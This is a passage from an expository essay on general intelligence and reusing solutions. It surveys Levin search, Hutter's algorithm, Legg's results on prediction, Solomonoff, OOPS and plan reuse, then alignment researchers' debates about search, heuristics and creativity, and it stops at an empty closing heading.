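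These shares limit how long Levin search can take. If some program of l bits can solve the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^l times as long as that program takes to run and have its answer checked. The factor depends on the program but not on the size of the instance. So even on harder and harder maps, Levin search is slower than the best map-colouring algorithm by at most a fixed factor, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm.

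The fixed factor is enormous. If a 20-bit program can solve a problem in one second, the upper limit on Levin search's running time is about twelve days. For a 100-bit program, about a dozen characters of text, the limit is nearly three trillion times the age of the universe. Researchers have still solved some difficult machine learning problems with adapted versions of the method.

Levin search is purely general-purpose, since it treats maps and proofs the same way. But it looks for a new program for each problem, and its basic form saves nothing for the next one. The program that succeeds might be an algorithm for colouring any map, or it might only print the colours for this one. As with NARS, whether Levin search counts as using an old method or a new one depends on the level of description.

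Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, argues that the factor need not be so large. Human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, he writes, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have "quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in". The factor depends on the language used to write the programs, because each wasted bit doubles the search time. Levin suspects that people broadly agree about what is neat or cumbersome because the brain uses an unusually economical language, but he says this is only a feeling. He asks, as an open mathematical question, whether a problem like three-colouring has an algorithm that no other can beat tenfold, even on some infinite subset of the instances.

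Levin's inference from human success is open to doubt. He calls these discoveries the collective achievements of many minds immersed in a huge number of papers. A mathematician who already knows the relevant theorems has much less left to find than a search that starts from nothing, so she may succeed even if her way of guessing is much less efficient.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as working it out. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids this by searching for a proof that a program is correct, so that nobody has to check its answers. The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, which can be a program that solves it slowly. Hutter's algorithm then does three things at once:

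- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs in a formal logic. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the specified answer and does so within some time limit.
- It spends another 10% working out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- It spends the other 80% running the program with the lowest time limit so far. It runs this program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever a faster one turns up.

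Hutter proves that, for any program that someone could in principle prove correct, his algorithm takes at most 5t + ds + c steps. Here t is the program's proven time limit for the input, s is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c depend on the program but not on the input. Calculating a time limit is usually quick, and c is fixed, so on large enough inputs the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the program's proven limit.

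Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes roughly n to the power 2.81. Suppose an unknown method needs only about n² log n steps and can be proved to work. Given only the standard method as its specification, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as many steps as the unknown method on very large tables.

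In practice, c is too large for this to be useful, because it doubles with every extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" but notes that the search through proofs doesn't depend on the input. If the algorithm saves its place in the search and its list of programs, it has to do this work only once for each type of problem.

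The theorem is also limited to programs that come with proofs of correctness and speed. Hutter adds this restriction because, as Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s, some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones. Hutter also writes that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems, so his algorithm, like GPS, doesn't answer Chapman's point that formulating a problem is often most of the work.

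### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms are both short, but in 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, showed that no simple program can be fully general at one central task, prediction, even with unlimited time, memory and data. His paper, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

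Even so, every predictor gets every digit wrong on some sequence. One can construct such a sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of its prediction, so if it predicts 0, the next digit is 1. The program that does this is the predictor plus a few lines to reverse its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

A predictor that can learn every sequence whose shortest program is at most n bits long must itself be at least about n bits long. It can't learn the sequence that contradicts its predictions, so the shortest program for that sequence must be longer than n bits, and the predictor is about as complex as that sequence. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, such as a long random string repeated forever, but not all sequences up to a level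 of complexity well above its own.

However, this result depends on sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The predictor runs all programs up to a certain length, discards those that disagree with the digits so far, and uses the first that remains to predict the next digit. Any sequence it can't learn takes so long to compute that nobody will ever see more than its beginning. So a simple general method exists for the sequences people could encounter, but like Levin search, it takes far too much time to be practical.

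The limit applies again if the predictor has realistic resources. Reversing a prediction takes almost no extra computation, so a fast predictor fails on some sequence that is nearly as fast to compute. Legg points out that similar arguments apply when the measure of complexity accounts for computation time. We should therefore expect a powerful and reasonably fast predictor to be complex.

Legg also proved that mathematicians can't identify the most powerful predictors by proof. Any consistent formal system that can express claims about what predictors learn has a threshold. If n is above it, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence whose shortest program is at most n bits long, even though such predictors exist. He estimates the threshold is on the order of 1,000 bits, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become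 mainly experimental. His theorems don't specify how a predictor must acquire its complexity. A designer might write all of it by hand, as the builders of expert systems did, or a short learning program might acquire most of it from data about other things before it receives the sequence.

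## What mathematics says about reusing old solutions

Basic Levin search keeps nothing from the problems it has already solved. Ray Solomonoff, who published the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity before Kolmogorov did, wanted a search that would get faster with experience. He tracked its progress with a measure called conceptual jump size.

The conceptual jump size of a problem is T/P, where T is the time needed to test a solution and P is the probability the system assigns to that solution before it starts searching. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff treats it as an upper limit on how long the system will take, because the system may find a faster solution than the one its trainer had in mind. In basic Levin search, a program of l bits has a probability of 1/2^l, so T/P equals T × 2^l, the limit given earlier.

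The reason for dividing by P comes from gambling. Suppose several bets offer the same prize but differ in price and chance of winning. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a gambler who wants to win as cheaply as possible should start with the bet that gives the best chance per dollar. A problem solver spends time instead of money, so it should try an idea with a 10% chance of working that takes a minute to test before one with a 30% chance that takes an hour.

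A faster computer reduces T, but experience can raise P, which can shorten the search much more. In one of Solomonoff's examples, a test takes a millionth of a second and the solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the search could take more than 300 years. If the system learns a vocabulary that halves the length of the solution's description, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes at most 100 seconds.

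### Why storing a solution is a bet

Suppose a robot has four basic commands, and a job requires ten commands in the right order. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. At a thousandth of a second each, the robot can try them all in about 17 minutes.

Suppose the robot stores a six-command routine from an earlier job as a fifth command. If the ten-command solution to a new job contains this routine, it has only five parts: the routine and four other commands. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five parts, about 335 times fewer than before, and the robot can try them all in about three seconds. But if the solution doesn't contain the routine, it still has ten parts, each with five options instead of four. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, about nine times more than before, and trying them all takes 2.7 hours.

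So with these numbers, storing the routine saves the robot time on average only if more than about 89% of its future jobs use it. The robot can limit the possible slowdown by dividing its time equally between searching with the four original commands and searching with all five. A job that uses the routine then takes at most 6,250 trials, and any other job takes at most twice as many trials as it did originally.

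Solomonoff's design updates its probabilities after each solved problem. It gives more weight to pieces that have often been useful and tries to learn the contexts in which each is useful. He found it easy to specify how a system should do this but difficult to make the system fast.

A good teacher can reduce the risk by choosing the order of the problems. If the robot first gets a job that needs only the six-command routine, it finds the routine within 4⁶ = 4,096 trials. The ten-command job then takes at most 3,125 more, so both jobs take at most 7,221 trials, compared with more than a million if the robot starts with the ten-command job. Solomonoff called such a series a training sequence, and worked on one that would take a machine from evaluating algebraic expressions to solving equations and eventually to calculus. The teacher does have to know which pieces the later problems will need.

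### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, published a search method that hedges in a similar way. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, calls it OOPS. It works through a series of tasks and permanently stores each program that succeeds. On the next task, it divides its time between two searches:

- It spends half the time on programs that begin with the latest successful program and add to it. It tests them only on the new task, because the old part finishes the earlier tasks before it reaches the addition.
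- It spends the other half on fresh programs. If the user wants one program for the whole series, a fresh program has to solve all the tasks so far.

Programs in either search can also run any stored program, or copy it and edit the copy. The programming language includes the instructions for this from the start, so storing another program doesn't make other programs less probable the way the robot's fifth command did. But as the store grows, OOPS needs longer instructions to pick out the right program.

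Schmidhuber proves a limit on how much time this method can waste. Suppose that, with the stored programs available, some program of probability P solves the task in k steps. An ideal search that divides its time according to these probabilities would take at most k/P steps. OOPS takes at most 8k/P, apart from some hardware overhead. It loses a factor of two by dividing its time between the two searches, another by starting with a short time limit and repeatedly doubling it, and a third by undoing the changes that failed programs made to the computer's memory. However, if P is tiny, even the ideal search is too slow to be practical.

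Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program, one that calls itself on smaller versions of the problem, can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others on top of it.

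OOPS started with 71 instructions and couldn't get beyond three disks within a week on an ordinary computer. Schmidhuber then had it start with 30 easier tasks, which were to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. For the first five tasks, it kept adding to its earlier code, which became long and clumsy. On the sixth, it found a short recursive program that worked for any number, and it solved the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds. This stage took about a third of a day.

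OOPS then worked on the disk puzzle, and after about three days it had a ten-instruction program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Running this program on all the puzzles up to 30 disks brought the total to about four days. The new program reuses the earlier program's building blocks for recursion but never runs that program. Its first three instructions make the earlier program's instructions more probable, and the other seven combine some of them into a new recursive procedure. Schmidhuber estimates that this sped up the search about a thousandfold.

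However, OOPS found the short program for 1s and 2s by starting afresh, so the five earlier solutions didn't help. Schmidhuber also helped the system considerably. He chose a training task with a similar recursive solution, told the system how to represent the pegs, and made some of the useful instructions more probable from the start. OOPS doesn't invent easier tasks for itself, and he warns that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone.

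Experience also helps only if the program still missing is short enough. Schmidhuber calculates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits of physics, might find a missing 200-bit program in a minute. He expects that OOPS would still fail to find a missing 300-bit program centuries from now.

### Changing an old plan

The robot and OOPS both gained from earlier tasks because the later tasks had something in common with the earlier ones. Computer scientists have also asked whether an old solution must help when the new problem is almost the same, and in the worst case it may not help at all.

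In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (1995), Nebel and Koehler studied planners, programs that look for a sequence of allowed actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. As far as anyone knows, the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They proved that changing an old plan is just as hard in the worst case, even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single condition.

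Suppose someone had a fast method for updating a plan whenever the goal gained one condition. To plan a dinner with ten requirements, she could start with an empty plan and add the requirements one at a time, updating the plan after each. Ten fast updates would give her the whole plan, so planning from scratch would be fast too. If planning from scratch is slow, then at least one of the updates must be slow, though the others may be fast.

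A planner can even make its work harder by trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler describe a class of problems that a planner can solve quickly from scratch, but where keeping as much of the old plan as possible is NP-hard. No one has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The planner must work out which of the old steps can stay, and this can be harder than finding a plan that works. Keeping old steps makes sense if changing them would cause disruption, as when a builder has already booked the electricians, but it isn't a reliable way to save planning time.

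Before changing an old plan, the planner also has to find a suitable one and match the objects in the old problem to those in the new one. Finding the best match is NP-hard as well, even for simple block-stacking puzzles, although a planner can quickly find some plan for those from scratch.

Nebel and Koehler also timed two existing systems. The first reused plans for stacking blocks that had all started on the table. Changing an old plan never took longer than making a new one if the new puzzle's blocks also started on the table, but it sometimes took more than five times as long if they started in less similar arrangements. With the second system, reuse saved time on handling email but always took longer than planning afresh on stacking blocks. This was because any block could correspond to any other, while a message couldn't correspond to a mailbox, so the blocks allowed more possible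 matches between old and new problems. The tests were small, and the first system ran without its special shortcuts for blocks, so the results show that reuse can be slower but not how often it is.

### When a good answer is enough

Researchers have found a similar pattern in reoptimization, where someone has the best solution to one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one. *Complexity and Approximation in Reoptimization* (Ausiello, Bonifaci and Escoffier, 2008) gives the example of a travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through the same thousand cities, plus a few others that change from time to time. It seems sensible to work hard on the route through the thousand cities once, then adjust it as needed.

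Speranza, Bertazzi and Archetti (2003) showed that when one city is added or removed, finding the new shortest route is still NP-hard, even if the old one is known. For added cities, this is because the salesman could otherwise start with three cities, which have only one round trip, and easily find the shortest route for a thousand by adding one city at a time.

But the old route does help him find a good new one. In the simplest method, he puts the new city wherever it lengthens the route least. Building the whole route this way from scratch can make it up to twice as long as the shortest one, but adding one city to the best route for the old cities makes it at most one and a half times as long, and takes very little computation. Both guarantees assume that going straight from one city to another is never longer than a detour. A slower method from 1976 also guarantees at most one and a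 half times the shortest length without using the old route, so here the old route mainly saves time. More elaborate methods that start from the old route guarantee at most four thirds of the shortest length.

For some problems the improvement is much greater. Suppose a host values some guests more than others, certain pairs refuse to be in the same room, and she wants the most valuable group that can meet. Unless all NP-hard problems of this kind can be solved quickly, no fast method that starts from scratch can guarantee her any fixed fraction of the best possible value. Now suppose somebody has already done the hard search and found the best group, worth 60 points, when a new guest worth 50 becomes available. Without the new guest, the new best group would be one she could have chosen before, so it would be worth at most 60. With the new guest, it is worth at most 110, so she gets more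 than half the best possible value by keeping the old group. Ausiello and colleagues prove that the better of the old group and the new guest alone is always worth at least half the best possible value.

Even this kind of help isn't always available. *Reusing Optimal TSP Solutions for Locally Modified Input Instances* considers a salesman whose travel costs can be any numbers, so a detour may be far cheaper than the direct road. It concludes that if the cost of one road changes, knowing the old best route gives him no better worst-case guarantee than starting from scratch.

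### Measuring how related two tasks are

All these results depend on how closely the old and new problems are related, but "related" means something different in each. Mahmud (2007), in *On Universal Transfer Learning*, proposed a general measure based on Kolmogorov complexity. Roughly, it is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution to the new task when given the solutions to the old ones. That program is very short when the new solution is a small variation on an old one, and about as long as it would be without the old solutions when they have nothing in common with the new one.

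An ideal learner considers every possible rule for a new task and gives more weight to those that take fewer bits to write given what it already knows. Mahmud and Ray show in *Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity* that its total expected squared error, over any number of examples, is at most about 0.69 times the number of bits needed to write the right rule given that knowledge. If the right rule takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but only 50 given an old rule, the limit falls from about 693 to about 35.

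They also prove that no other computable way of using old tasks has a limit that is lower by more than a constant. The constant depends on how complicated the other method is, but not on the new task or the number of examples. Ignoring the old tasks is one such method, so even unrelated experience can't harm an ideal learner much. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) similarly shows that access to a trained AI model can reduce a task's complexity but never increase it.

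No program can compute these lengths exactly, so Mahmud and Ray tested a rough substitute on decision trees, which classify cases by asking a series of questions. They trained trees on one database and used them to help train a tree on a fifth of the data in another. Transfer reduced the error rate in all 12 experiments. For example, errors in classifying Australian credit applications fell from 23.2% to about 15%. But trees trained on German credit applications helped no more than trees trained on hepatitis patients or on proteins from bacteria. So the transfer probably carried over something general, such as how large a useful tree tends to be, rather than knowledge about credit.

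The theorem is consistent with the finding that reusing a plan can take longer than making a new one. Mahmud and Ray count prediction errors and allow the learner unlimited computing time, while Nebel and Koehler measure time. An old solution need not make a learner much less accurate, but checking whether it is relevant can take longer than starting from scratch.

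## Alignment theorists on how a general intelligence is built

Levin search can handle a huge range of problems but is far too slow, and a stored solution speeds up a search only if it suits the new problem. A practical general intelligence must solve many kinds of problems quickly. Some of the most detailed proposals for how it might do this come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Alignment researchers care about the question because the best way to control a system may depend on how it works inside. They have mostly debated it in essays and online discussions, using more examples than experiments.

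### General-purpose search and relaxation

John Wentworth (2022) makes the case for general-purpose search in *What's General-Purpose Search*, using humans as his model. Over a couple of years, one acquaintance's job included building a prototype of an office, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The acquaintance probably didn't have a separate method ready for each. Wentworth concludes that people have a search process they can apply to almost any goal, although he thinks most people seldom use it and mainly rely on habit.

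GPS had a process of this kind too, and too many possible plans defeated it. Heuristics reduce the number, but on the usual view somebody has to supply them for each subject. Wentworth's answer is that a solver can generate its own heuristics. One way is relaxation, which means dropping most of a problem's constraints, solving the easy version that remains, and using that solution as a guide while putting the constraints back. (The planning heuristic in GPS, which left out details, was an early relative.)

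The main constraint in a maze is that one can't walk through walls. Without it, the best route is a straight line to the exit, and its length is easy to calculate. Putting the walls back only rules out routes, so the straight-line distance is a lower limit on how far there is still to go.

A standard algorithm called A* uses such limits. For each partial route, it adds the distance already walked to the straight-line distance remaining, then extends the route with the lowest total. Suppose one passage has taken 6 metres and ends 10 metres from the exit, while another has taken 9 metres and ends 5 metres from it. The totals are 16 and 14, so A* extends the second. If that passage bends away, so that the exit is still 7 metres off after 12 metres of walking, its total rises to 19 and A* returns to the first. Once A* has a complete route of 18 metres through the first passage, it can discard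 the second without following it to the end.

Relaxation also works on problems that don't involve geometry. Suppose a woman wants to cook a curry tonight and has no ingredients. A complete plan would include unlocking the front door, crossing the road, paying and carrying everything home. She ignores nearly all of that at first and considers only which shops have what she needs and when they close, which leaves a supermarket across town that closes at eight. Then she restores other constraints. She has to pay, and her bank card is at the office, so getting the card becomes a smaller problem of the same kind. The office is on the bus route, so she plans to stop there first. If she remembers that the office closes at six, she adds that constraint to the simplified problem and solves it again. She never has to plan how to get through the front door, because it has never been an obstacle.

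Relaxing a problem takes skill in choosing which constraints to drop. If the solver drops them all, the easy version is trivial and gives no guidance, but if she drops too few, it is as hard as the original. Some guides also mislead, as straight-line distance does in a spiral. A solver can only drop constraints she has already recognised, so relaxation starts after much of the work Chapman considers most important, deciding how to describe the problem.

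### Which heuristics should transfer

Wentworth also holds that heuristics depend mostly on the environment and little on the goal. The straight-line distance helps with a trip between any two points in the maze, and in most other mazes too. Closing times and bus routes matter to the woman whether she wants rice, batteries or a birthday card, and money helps with most things she might want.

If he is right, a solver who knows an environment well should handle new goals there quickly, but slow down in a new environment even when the goal is the same. In her first week in a foreign city, the woman may need an hour to plan the shopping for the same curry. Her old plan and her knowledge of the buses are useless there, but she still knows how to simplify a problem and then put the details back.

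Wentworth's claim can't hold for every problem. In Nebel and Koehler's worst case, the goal changes by one condition while the environment stays the same, and the old plan still doesn't help. But Wentworth is describing what usually happens, and he supports his claim with examples. Testing it would require changing the goal and the environment separately and measuring how much each change slows the solver down.

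### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a general intelligence would get most of its ability from search. He and Wentworth were discussing a proposal to make an AI system safe by finding its internal search process and giving it a different goal. Shah pointed out that search takes a lot of computation. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then the result depends mainly on how good the heuristics are at proposing plans.

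A simple calculation supports his claim. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve and the system can always recognise the best one, the best of ten random plans will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of a million about 4.9. Considering a hundred thousand times as many plans therefore improves the result by about 3.3 standard deviations. A system that still considers only ten would gain the same amount if its typical plan improved by 3.3 standard deviations.

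Another participant in the discussion gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its search chose among whole moves, each of which matters to the game, and never had to consider individual muscle movements, because its designers had already defined the moves as its actions. But the same participant thought general planning was still needed for hard problems, where nobody has defined the useful actions or collected examples. There a system has to plan experiments to find things out.

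Shah's other point was that good heuristics for A* are very specific to the setting and the goal. Wentworth replied that relaxation produces them automatically. Shah then described two possible designs. In one, the whole system is a single search with one permanent goal. Training would then presumably fill it with shortcuts for that goal, and little about it would be general. In the other, the system sets itself subgoals and passes each one to a search routine. Wentworth had the second design in mind, with the routine also calling itself on smaller problems, as the woman did when she planned how to fetch her card. Because the routine receives a different goal each time, it can't rely on shortcuts for just one.

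Shah granted that a trained system could work this way and that his argument about efficiency doesn't clearly apply to it. But he expected real systems to be closely fitted to the subjects they had trained on, with search playing a minor role. Wentworth and Shah both accept that a capable system has heuristics as well as search, but they disagree about where most of the heuristics come from. Wentworth thinks a general process can produce them when they are needed, while Shah thinks the system has mostly learned them in advance, subject by subject, and that they won't help much elsewhere.

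### Compact and ensemble intelligence

If Shah is right, improving a system in one subject should do little to improve it in others. The pseudonymous DragonGod (2022) worked out what would follow for AI progress in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*. DragonGod calls general intelligence compact if a single efficient method works across real-world subjects without being made up of many narrow ones. The alternative is an ensemble of narrow methods and something that selects, creates and coordinates them.

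A method can be short to describe without being compact in this sense. DragonGod gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every program consistent with what it has observed. Levin search would presumably fail the test for the same reason, since its few lines of instructions run every narrow program.

If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at forecasting the weather should also get better at forecasting elections, because it has improved the method it uses for both. Under the ensemble hypothesis, it would have to learn to forecast elections separately.

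DragonGod infers that AI progress would be much slower if general intelligence needs a new solution for each problem. Within one subject, each further gain in accuracy tends to be worth less. For an insurer, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% avoids nine mistakes in every hundred predictions, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% avoids less than one. If the gains also don't spread to other subjects, investors may stop paying for more intelligence long before it reaches its limits. DragonGod notes an exception for contests where the winner takes most of the prize, since a slightly better prediction can then be worth a great deal.

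A reader of the essay asked why an AI couldn't learn every subject, given that many copies can run in parallel. This is a serious difficulty for the argument about speed, because progress could be fast even if skill in one subject never helped with another. A doctor would have to study for years to become an engineer, but a developer can train one model on both medicine and engineering. That may take a lot of work, but nobody has to repeat it for each copy.

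### What brains suggest

DragonGod leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Even face recognition is narrower than it seems. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In a study of white infants, three-month-olds recognised familiar faces from four ethnic groups, while nine-month-olds recognised only those from their own group.

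However, the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading braille, so that region can evidently learn more than one job. The findings on babies also fit a general learner quite well, because babies' skill with faces narrows to fit the ones they see. Brain damage shows how an adult brain has arranged its finished skills, but a single process could still have produced many of them. DragonGod suspects that people have some general machinery for abstraction, planning and learning, and that it works by building specialised circuits.

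DragonGod also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, reasoning that if the world had enough structure for one method to exploit, humans would probably use that method. But the essay acknowledges that evolution may never have found it.

### A general way of learning narrow methods

Another reader argued that there are three possibilities. An intelligence might apply one process to everything without adapting it. It might have a fixed set of specialised processes and be unable to go far beyond them. Or it might need specialised processes but be able to make new ones as required. The reader thought humans combine the last two, and that the important difference is whether an intelligence can make new processes.

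DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis had always meant an intelligence that makes its own narrow methods, since a fixed set could never cover enough problems. That makes the two hypotheses much less opposed than they first appear, because the process that makes the narrow methods is itself general. The version of Soar that configured computers similarly compiled general knowledge into fast rules for that task.

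DragonGod and the reader still disagreed about which improvements carry over from one subject to another. If such a system becomes better at making methods, DragonGod expects it to learn the next subject faster, but not to become more accurate in all the subjects it already knows. The reader answered that a single unchanging process would face a similar limit. Someone who gets good at chess learns a lot about particular arrangements of chess pieces, and none of that helps with Go, no matter how unified the mind that learned it. A test of transfer should therefore measure how well a system does on a new problem at first separately from how quickly it improves.

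### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated a similar question in 2008. Hanson thought a capable mind consists mostly of many tools and pieces of knowledge. People and firms build these up gradually and trade them, so he expected AI to advance across the whole economy without one project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than the accumulated tools and knowledge, and that a system built on those insights might improve itself very quickly.

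Yudkowsky relied heavily on human evolution, and a wiki entry called *general intelligence* makes a similar argument. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two species share about 95% of their DNA, yet humans learn a much wider range of skills. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside. A small biological difference seems to have produced one very general ability. Hanson attributed this range to culture. Once people could copy one another's discoveries, useful tools accumulated, and a modern engineer's range of skills owes a great deal to them.

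Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple design could replace a great deal of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that one excellent tool for board games is little evidence of how many tools a general intelligence needs. Language models have since provided some support for both views. One basic design and training method now covers law, chemistry and programming, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but the models need to learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content.

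Recent rates of discovery offer a rough check on whether gains spread across fields. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public records in several fields up to August 2026. The number of security flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 in just over seven months of 2026. Mathematics also seemed to speed up, though this was harder to measure. There was no clear acceleration in seven areas of optimisation, such as the strength of a chess program and the speed of software for solving planning problems.

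We would expect such unevenness if gains in one field didn't carry over to others. But the same analysis suggests several other explanations, including that people may have spent far more on looking for security flaws and that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that we should expect uneven ability from AI anyway. On its account, general intelligence is "not a unified capacity" but an ability to reach many goals in many environments, and an AI system can be superhuman at one task and make surprising mistakes on another. That describes the pattern well, but a single general learner would also produce it if it had much more practice in some subjects than in others.

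### Does using an idea create new ones?

Most of these accounts treat making a method and using it as separate activities. In *A Strong Mind Continues Its Trajectory of Creativity*, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) doubts that a powerful mind can keep them separate. By "creativity" he means producing new understanding rather than copying it. He thinks a mind that greatly surpasses those around it can't have got there by copying them, and that whatever made it creative is probably still active whenever it does anything.

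One of Benson-Tilsen's examples comes from chess. Players learn early on to "develop" their pieces, which means bringing them out quickly to useful squares. But the best move in a game may block the player's own bishop if it also stops something the opponent was planning. To see this, the player has to work out what development means in that position, including which pieces the move delays and for how long, and weigh that against the threat. He calls this unfolding an idea, and thinks it makes up much of the work of having a new idea.

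His other main example is the invention of writing. Early scripts such as Egyptian hieroglyphs and Mesopotamian cuneiform combined signs for words with signs for sounds. A scribe who had no sign for "speaking" could write the sign for "mouth" to indicate the general meaning, followed by the sign for a word that began with the right sound. The scribe was only trying to write a sentence with the signs he had. Benson-Tilsen speculates that many small solutions like this added up to new scripts, and he sees no clear line between using old signs and inventing new ones. The alphabet may have begun in a similar way, when Canaanite slaves used signs only for the first sounds of the words those signs stood for.

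Even storing a solution involves some of this work. To reuse the solution, a mind has to record when it might be relevant, and may have to adjust its other ideas to fit. The man who used a magnet to get his keys out of the grating had to associate the method with metal objects in hard-to-reach places. Otherwise, the screw behind the washing machine wouldn't have reminded him of the grating.

These examples support the claim that using an idea sometimes takes creativity, but not that it always does. A cashier adding up a bill doesn't have to adapt the idea of addition. Adjustment matters when the context is new in some relevant way, as Ryle also said of the teacher and the fractions. It took many scribes centuries to turn their small solutions into a script, so that example shows what a culture can do by saving its improvisations, but doesn't show that each scribe's thinking improved as he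 wrote.

Benson-Tilsen considered it possible to do all this unfolding and then forget it, but "delicate, probably unnatural". Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that neural networks already seem to do this. A language model may reason through a difficult question and then keep nothing, because its weights don't change while it answers. If ordinary engineering produces such systems, unfolding something without keeping it can't be very delicate. Benson-Tilsen replied that people do something crucial when they perform the same tasks that the models don't, even where the models' answers are just as good.

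Demski's objection shows that a system can be useful without learning from each use, but not whether such a system could become as capable as the minds Benson-Tilsen is discussing. Benson-Tilsen's reply is hard to test because he claims that two performances can match and still differ in something important.

### Whether language models have ideas of their own

The two discussed this again in mid-2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long written exchange about how soon AI might surpass humans. Benson-Tilsen distinguished copying an idea from arriving at it oneself, even if other people had it first. He said children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word "chair" to it. He thought language models largely took their concepts from human writing.

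Demski thought models were already "a little bit creative, rather than zero". He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had only attached a new name to a concept it already had, which by his earlier distinction would be like learning the word for a chair.

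They also disagreed about how models might learn to discover things. Benson-Tilsen observed that mathematicians rarely write down their false starts or the ideas they dropped after ten seconds, so training a model on their papers gives it the results without the process that led to them. Demski expected a different kind of training to help, in which developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it reason at length, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. As the problems get harder, he argued, the model will eventually have to invent new abstractions while it works.

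In Demski's experience, the models of the time explained category theory, a branch of mathematics, very well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar way. Their proofs of new theorems usually contained a hidden error. But he didn't think they needed much creativity to speed up AI research. If a model could find, combine and implement every good idea that people had already published, its users might be able to build something far more capable. Benson-Tilsen compared this to expecting ever larger teams of horses to pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented replacements for horses. By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

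A reader of the exchange replied to Benson-Tilsen that creativity is mostly combining concepts. The reader argued that exceptionally clever people think faster, have better building blocks, and find the ones that matter more quickly. The reader thought the models lacked the habit of noticing when their thinking had gone wrong and the ability to stick to a plan for a long time. Benson-Tilsen didn't think differences between people were a good guide to what makes humans intelligent, because nearly every child already does the impressive part by making sense of the world.

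The reader's view fits the man with the magnet and the string, and the program that OOPS found for the Towers of Hanoi, but it doesn't explain how a mind finds the few combinations of concepts worth trying. There are more than 166 million ways to choose three concepts from a thousand, and almost all of the combinations are worthless. Shah's point about plans was the same. The view also doesn't explain where the concepts came from. Benson-Tilsen once suggested training a model on texts with all mention of angular momentum removed, to see whether it would come up with the idea. He later decided that the test was badly defined, because the concept had developed gradually alongside others, and it was unclear which of those the researchers should also remove.

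### What has happened since

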